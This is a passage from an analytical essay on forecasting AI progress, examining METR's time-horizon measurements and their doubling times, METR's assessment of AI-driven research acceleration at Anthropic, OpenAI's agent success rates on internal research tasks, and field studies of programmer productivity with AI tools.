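Some of the best-known backers of scaling talk about it in the same conditional way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe" but empirical regularities, and that he was betting they would continue but wasn't certain. He said that extending the curves would bring very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, but that a shortage of data or a war over Taiwan could stop progress first, and he could still imagine it taking a hundred years. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told a conference the same month that scaling laws are "not physical laws", and he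 welcomed some scepticism about them. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his co-authors Clare and Prunkl judged capabilities "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". They reasoned that models had improved a great deal that year largely without bigger training runs, so developers probably had more techniques left to find.

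None of these statements guarantees a return on investment, which also depends on what customers will pay and how soon a rival can sell them the same thing for less. Investors may still treat a chart as a guarantee. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve on METR's chart of time horizons rising.

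### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR hired programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. Models almost always complete the tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer.

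For each model, METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to these results. If H is the model's 50 percent time horizon and t is the length of a task,

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

This is the same kind of curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with β as the steepness. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, at 50 and 80 percent success, imply a β of about 0.4. With that value, a model completes 60 percent of tasks that are half as long as its horizon and 40 percent of tasks that are twice as long.

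The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the first version, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. The second objection affects the length of the horizons more than their trend. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by adding the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual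 difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias because the data for it were not public. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

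### Choosing where the trend begins

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times for three starting dates, using the old and new task sets. The last column extends each new trend to the end of 2027, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Trend begins in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 |
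|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 80 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 310 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 2,100 hours |

The first and last rows start from the same model and differ only in the doubling time. One forecasts a horizon of two working weeks and the other about a working year, 26 times as long. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corrected a flaw that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth, but that is small next to a 26-fold gap. The required success rate matters more than this correction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 percent success was about an eleventh of its horizon at 50 percent. If that ratio held, the two forecasts would shrink to about one working day and five working weeks.

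A longer record averages out the luck of individual releases, but it includes years in which developers used different methods. A trend that begins in 2024 describes present methods better, but it rests on fewer models. It also starts during the plateau that followed GPT-4, which makes the later rise look steeper. The estimates also changed within months. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. By January 2026, stronger models and a different set of tasks had cut the estimate for the period since 2024 to 89 days. The new tasks alone lowered the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper.

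Part of the fast growth may also come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. In the new fit, longer tasks were barely harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

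The individual releases are consistent with this. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every 80 days. It then doubled about every 113 days to reach 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. Two intervals between single models can't prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that an 89-day doubling measured partly on the easy stretch will continue on the harder one.

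The middle row agrees best with the broader benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, although he argues against such extrapolations overall. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This checks consistency but isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from models on METR's own chart.

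### What happens at the top of the task set

To locate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks that it usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed timed runs of only 5 of them, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. With β at 0.4, a difference of ten percentage points in success rate near the horizon corresponds to about one doubling in task length. A model that solves three more of the 31 tasks, or about ten percent, could therefore have roughly twice the estimated horizon.

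Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Extending the 196-day trend from Opus 4.5 to the release date of Opus 4.6 gives about 7 hours, and extending the 89-day trend gives about 9. Both fall inside the interval, so the most discussed data point of that winter was consistent with both a forecast of two weeks and a forecast of a year.

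METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. The slower trend gives about 8 hours for that month and the faster one about 14, so the result favours the faster trend. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so a lower bound of 16 hours is weak evidence for any particular rate.

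METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart. Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

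Models are improving at these tasks too. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade of "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two grades on a rough scale are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The exponential trend is therefore evidence about work that a program can score. A forecaster who applies it to research as a whole, or to ordinary jobs, is assuming that progress there follows the same trend.

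### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Growth that is heading for a limit often follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. Take today's level as 1 and suppose that growth has a ceiling K. After enough time for n doublings at the initial pace, the common logistic form of the curve gives

level = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2ⁿ)

| Time, in doublings at the initial pace | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 100 |
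|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doublings, growth with a ceiling at 100 times today's level is only about 7 percent below growth with no ceiling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half its estimated horizon to 2.3 times that estimate, so a single measurement could not reveal such a small shortfall. Combining many measurements would only partly help, because exponential growth that was 3 percent slower would produce the same shortfall. The two curves differ by a factor of 2.3 only after seven doublings, when the growth with a ceiling is already more than halfway to it.

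An unbroken exponential record is equally compatible with a ceiling a few years away and with no ceiling. A sceptic who draws an S-curve through the data therefore has to estimate the ceiling's height from other evidence, such as the supply of text or power.

Growth faster than exponential is just as hard to recognise early. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first three doublings then take 2.7 times as long as the first, instead of 3 times, which is a small difference in noisy data. But the horizon would double infinitely many times within ten times the length of the first doubling, or 40 months if the first doubling took four. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a curve of this kind in one version of the forecasts behind its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The reasoning is that a system able to do any task a person can do would have no finite time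 horizon, so its growth has to speed up at some point before such a system exists. This argument is based on what a time horizon would mean for such a system, and the data so far neither confirm nor exclude it.

### One trend, several techniques

Moore's law is the best-known example of a trend that lasted longer than the methods behind it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The revised pace held for decades, although no single technique could have sustained it.

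Chip manufacturers replaced one type of transistor with another that used less power. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, and processor speeds stalled at a few gigahertz because faster chips would have overheated. Engineers kept adding transistors but arranged them into several processors working side by side. Later they built transistors that stand up from the surface like fins, and began printing patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Someone who judged progress by clock speed would have seen a plateau of about twenty years, even though the number of transistors kept growing.

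But Moore's law depended on the industry continually increasing its effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Language models have already advanced through several successive techniques, and their budgets have grown much faster than the semiconductor industry's did. So the analogy supports the idea that a new technique can take over when an old one yields less, but it can't show that one will arrive in time. It also suggests that the trend would slow if spending stopped growing. People still discuss Moore's law because it lasted, and trends that ended early, such as the rising speed of passenger aircraft, are less famous.

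A fairer sample has to include many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 of them. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock that is never undone. In its simplest form, their formula for the error of a forecast is

typical error = σ × √(τ + τ² / m)

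where σ is the usual size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend itself, an error that adds up every year. When the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, the two contribute equally, and beyond that the misjudged trend contributes more.

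If we apply this method to time horizons and assume a four-year record with yearly shocks of about one doubling, the typical error one year ahead is 1.1 doublings, so the result could easily be 2.2 times higher or lower than the forecast. That factor grows to 3.3 after two years, 7 after four and 30 after eight. Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. They also found that shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next, which widens the range further. But the method assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, so a forecaster has to consider separately whether progress might reach a ceiling or AI might speed up its own development.

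### A small forecast for 2027

One way to extend a trend without assuming that it must continue is to give each possibility a probability. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, it would be about 45 hours at the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, made a slightly lower estimate, which Naam's essay reproduces. He used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

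| What happens in 2027 | Probability | Doublings in the year | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 20% | 1 | 90 hours, or about two working weeks |
| Continuation | 55% | 2.8 | 310 hours, or about eight working weeks |
| Acceleration | 25% | 5.6 | 2,100 hours, or about a working year |

Each probability is a judgement based on evidence. A slowdown to one doubling a year would count as a plateau. On Epoch AI's index, the one plateau since GPT-4 lasted 14 of about 44 months, which would suggest a probability of nearly a third. The figure should be lower because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, and because the shortages of text and power are unlikely to slow progress within a year. But it should not be close to zero, because investors can withdraw quickly, companies or governments may slow development on purpose, and Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning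 becomes expensive once it takes up much of the training budget.

The main evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined unreleased models, training data and computing records. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. If the best time horizon grew 1.9 times as fast as before, it would double about every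 69 days, close to the pace in the table's last row.

There are several reasons not to give acceleration a higher probability. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Even if AI did cause most of the speed-up, progress at one company can differ from progress at the frontier, and the public index had risen at about its usual pace up to September.

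The median of this forecast is about 310 hours, but the average is about 720 because the horizon in the acceleration scenario is so long. Doubling the probability of a slowdown to 40 percent, with the extra 20 points taken from continuation, would leave the median in the same scenario and lower the average by only 6 percent. Halving the probability of acceleration instead would lower the average by about a third. For anyone preparing for the effects of very capable AI, the evidence for acceleration therefore deserves more attention than the exact chance of a slow year.

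### Other forecasts and their definitions

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research and development | At least about an even chance in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
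| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Course of AI progress up to 2030 | No date; stall, slowdown, continuation and acceleration are all plausible |

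The AI Futures Project revised its forecast after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seems to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate in the table comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with the group in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance slightly below 50 percent. He thinks some people are overreacting to the assessment and others should have changed their minds months earlier.

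The small forecast above gives a lower probability than either. It puts the chance of acceleration at only 25 percent, and even a year-long horizon on checkable tasks would not mean that AI can choose research directions or design useful tests. To reach 50 percent, a forecaster has to believe that acceleration is likely and that AI's judgement will improve quickly along with its other abilities. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, goes further and sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow so soon an outlier even among people who work on AI safety. Christiano's forecast is also about harm, which depends on safeguards and people's actions as well as on capability.

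Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines general AI with long lists of criteria. To count as "weakly general", a single AI has to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a language test and on school mathematics, and learn an old video game from limited practice. The question about the first general system adds a harder conversation test and requires the AI to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, so a system could do all office work and still not qualify. In a copy of Metaculus's question list of 26 July, the forecast dates for the two questions are four years apart, though much the same group of people answered both, which shows how much a definition can change a forecast.

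The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, sets a different high bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI has to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. The years 2047 and 2050 are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing that such a system exists before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80 percent. Combined with a conditional median of 2050, this gives only about a 40 percent chance by that year. Reading 2050 as the year by which the experts consider such a system more likely than not therefore overstates their optimism.

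Different definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would pass 80,000 hours, about the length of a working life, around the end of 2030. The institute's experts must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or doubt that it applies to most occupations. They answered in April and May, before METR published its assessment or its November update, so some may since have moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project also expects a feedback loop in which automated researchers soon solve the remaining problems. Without such a loop, many years could pass between an AI that does all AI research and one that outperforms good lawyers, therapists and managers at their jobs.

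## Whether gains on tests are gains in real work

Language models' test scores could keep rising while most jobs change little, because doing well on a test is different from doing a day's work. By 2018 language models scored higher than people on a test of reading comprehension but were useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The need for checking could be a lasting limit on their usefulness. If a person has to review everything a model produces, the time spent on review limits the time saved, however high the model scores. The reverse is also possible, since people may keep finding better uses for models whose scores have stopped rising.

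The most detailed evidence about use comes from AI companies, whose staff work with unreleased models. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The same month, an analysis of data from OpenAI and Google concluded that agents there were reliable only on tasks of a few minutes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so its conclusions depend on the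 company's records and employees' accounts.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access to them. The 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models. These models also made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely than a single jump.

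The 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the METR team settled on about twice the old rate, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

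METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast on the central estimate. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

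The employees' estimates were much higher. In informal polls they put their speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these polls little weight, since staff had answered with emoji reactions on Slack. Even if the estimates were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of the company's overall speed. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of a project's steps 12 times faster, while the rest, the training runs and decisions, take as long as before. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half its former time. Even if the faster steps took no time at all, the project would be only 2.2 times as fast.

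Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

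METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious than METR's, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and might have had reason to want a report of rapid progress. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. It concluded that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

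The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as a safety threshold. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR looked for major obstacles to progress in the next twelve months, in algorithms, data and the computation needed for training and experiments, and found none. Because METR had so much access, its search is better evidence against an imminent wall than anything outsiders can infer from published scores. But METR was not confident in the result. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to "messy" tasks, which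 are harder to define and grade. On the other hand, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect in the real world, according to METR's summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### Tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its figures for code written and experiments run.

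A second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration*, followed on 18 November. On tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and at 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

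In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete 80 percent of the time. Using OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon, he puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. When he converted scores on the capabilities index into time horizons, he got roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario's schedule were more than 100 times too long.

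Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than the tests imply, so the gap between tests and real work is widening. If both improved at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would only be a delay of about 20 months, or about five doublings at one every four months.

This result depends heavily on the success rate chosen, as a rough calculation shows. If we treat each band of OpenAI's tasks as a single length (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and draw an S-shaped curve like METR's through the two success rates, we get a horizon for each month.

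| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months, growing nearly as fast as the horizons on METR's tests. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but the 80 percent horizon hardly moved because they still failed too many short ones. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore chart the same success rates differently and reach opposite conclusions about the pace of progress.

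The 80 percent figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two bands. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the calculated 80 percent horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, because the worse result would have made the curve steeper. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is better supported because he used a fuller set of task lengths, and its agreement with this calculation is partly luck.

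### What could explain the gap

The gap is much smaller at 50 percent success. Extending the 131-day trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 30 hours in mid-October, about 13 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data. Part of the 33-fold difference therefore comes from requiring 80 percent success.

Much of the rest of the gap may come from whose time the researchers count. METR times skilled people who are new to the code they work on, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code well. In 2025, METR compared the two kinds of worker on a few problems from its own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Naam mentions a factor of up to 10. If a task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 22, the gap at 50 percent success nearly disappears, and the gap at 80 percent shrinks to about a factor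 of three. This would bring the two sets of measurements closer, but it would not make the agents more useful to OpenAI, because the company would otherwise give the work to an insider.

Unclear or impossible tasks shorten an agent's measured time horizon more when the required success rate is high. METR's set consists largely of tasks that someone has completed, but a researcher at work may ask for something that can't be done. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours on clear tasks, and its success rate falls with task length as METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply. If one task in ten is impossible, its measured 50 percent horizon falls to about 7 hours. Its 80 percent horizon falls from 54 minutes to 16, because it now has to succeed at 89 percent of the possible tasks to reach 80 percent overall. Naam adjusted for this problem, but small errors in the adjustment could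 change his figure a good deal.

Automatic scoring inflates test results. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code changes, called pull requests, that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Some of the code broke something else or didn't meet the project's standards. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But if maintainers rejected half of all passing work however long the task, an agent could never reach 80 percent success by their standard, even on one-minute tasks. OpenAI's researchers similarly complain that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research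 tasks*.

People also choose which tasks to delegate, which can bias success rates either way. If researchers give agents only jobs they expect the agents to finish, success rates will be high. If they give a better model harder jobs, the rates will understate its improvement. OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks are delegated may account for part of its agents' improvement, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if researchers delegated only the monitoring of training runs, with 79 percent success, and the writing of serving code, with 25 percent, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths would raise overall success from 36 to 47 percent without any change in the model.

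Together these differences could account for the whole gap in level. They are a weaker explanation for why the 80 percent horizon grew so slowly, because a constant difference in timing or scoring wouldn't change the growth rate. Growth may have been slow because researchers kept moving to harder tasks, or because models really do become reliable more slowly than they learn to do long tasks. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

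### How closely METR's tasks resemble work

Witkin argues that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR lists five ways in which its original tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score them all, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model then tested succeeded more than 30 percent of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

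In METR's 2025 paper, models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at about the same rate on both halves. Their overall performance therefore overstates how well they do messy work, though the rate of improvement may still be informative. Both results cover models up to early 2025, and even the messier tasks had clear goals and automatic scoring.

Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its main collection. Solutions to 11 of these were public, and for another 10 the tasks were public. Memorised answers would raise a model's horizon, and would also make progress look faster if newer models had memorised more of them. But nobody had published answers to the internal research tasks in OpenAI's workplace data, and success on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled between March and October. Memorisation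 is therefore unlikely to explain most of the recent progress.

Witkin's remaining objections concern the people whose times METR recorded. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slowness. But the fastest person on each task also received a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. If the average was four hours, someone earning $75 an hour would lose $75 in wages by finishing an hour early but could gain $300 by being fastest. Anyone who thought they could win therefore had a strong reason to hurry. The small sample is a better objection, but it matters less for the trend, as noted earlier.

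### Better AI or more resources

According to Naam, Imas and Garicano found that growing inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up at Anthropic, which leaves open how much AI contributed. This finding seems to contradict METR's guess of 80 percent, but METR confidently excluded only one input, growth in training computation. A company can also hire more researchers, buy more data and run more experiments, each of which could speed up progress without help from AI.

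Some of the disagreement may be about what to call an input. In October the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Researchers ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If this activity speeds up research, METR would credit AI, while an economist could credit the computation the agents use, and both could be describing the same cause.

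Forecasts depend partly on whether the gain would continue if spending stopped growing. If agents become more useful at the same cost, each generation can help build the next one faster. If the gain comes from running more agents, it will slow when budget growth slows. Naam estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that AI's effect on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He made that estimate before METR's assessment, and noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

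### Programmers outside the AI companies

The best-known field experiment found that AI made programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) covers 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks could involve AI. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The experiment covered few people and tools that are now old, but it still gives strong reason to distrust self-reports, including those in Anthropic's polls.

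METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and published early results the next February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first experiment now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect. AI tools had become so popular that many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without them, which made the comparison unreliable. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger for this reason.

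Faster work on one task may also create work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, programmers in the adopting projects added three to five times as much code as before, but this gain vanished after two months. The code stayed about 40 percent more complex, and automatic checks gave about 30 percent more warnings. The added complexity helped slow later work. These projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, and newer agents may write cleaner code or tidy up code that earlier ones wrote.

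Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect on coding, software releases and downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and agree on changes, so faster coding doesn't speed up a release by the same factor. Downloads depend on how much software people want, so a programmer might release a better program sooner without gaining users. The download figures are therefore good evidence that more code does not automatically bring more economic benefit, but weak evidence about what the models can do.

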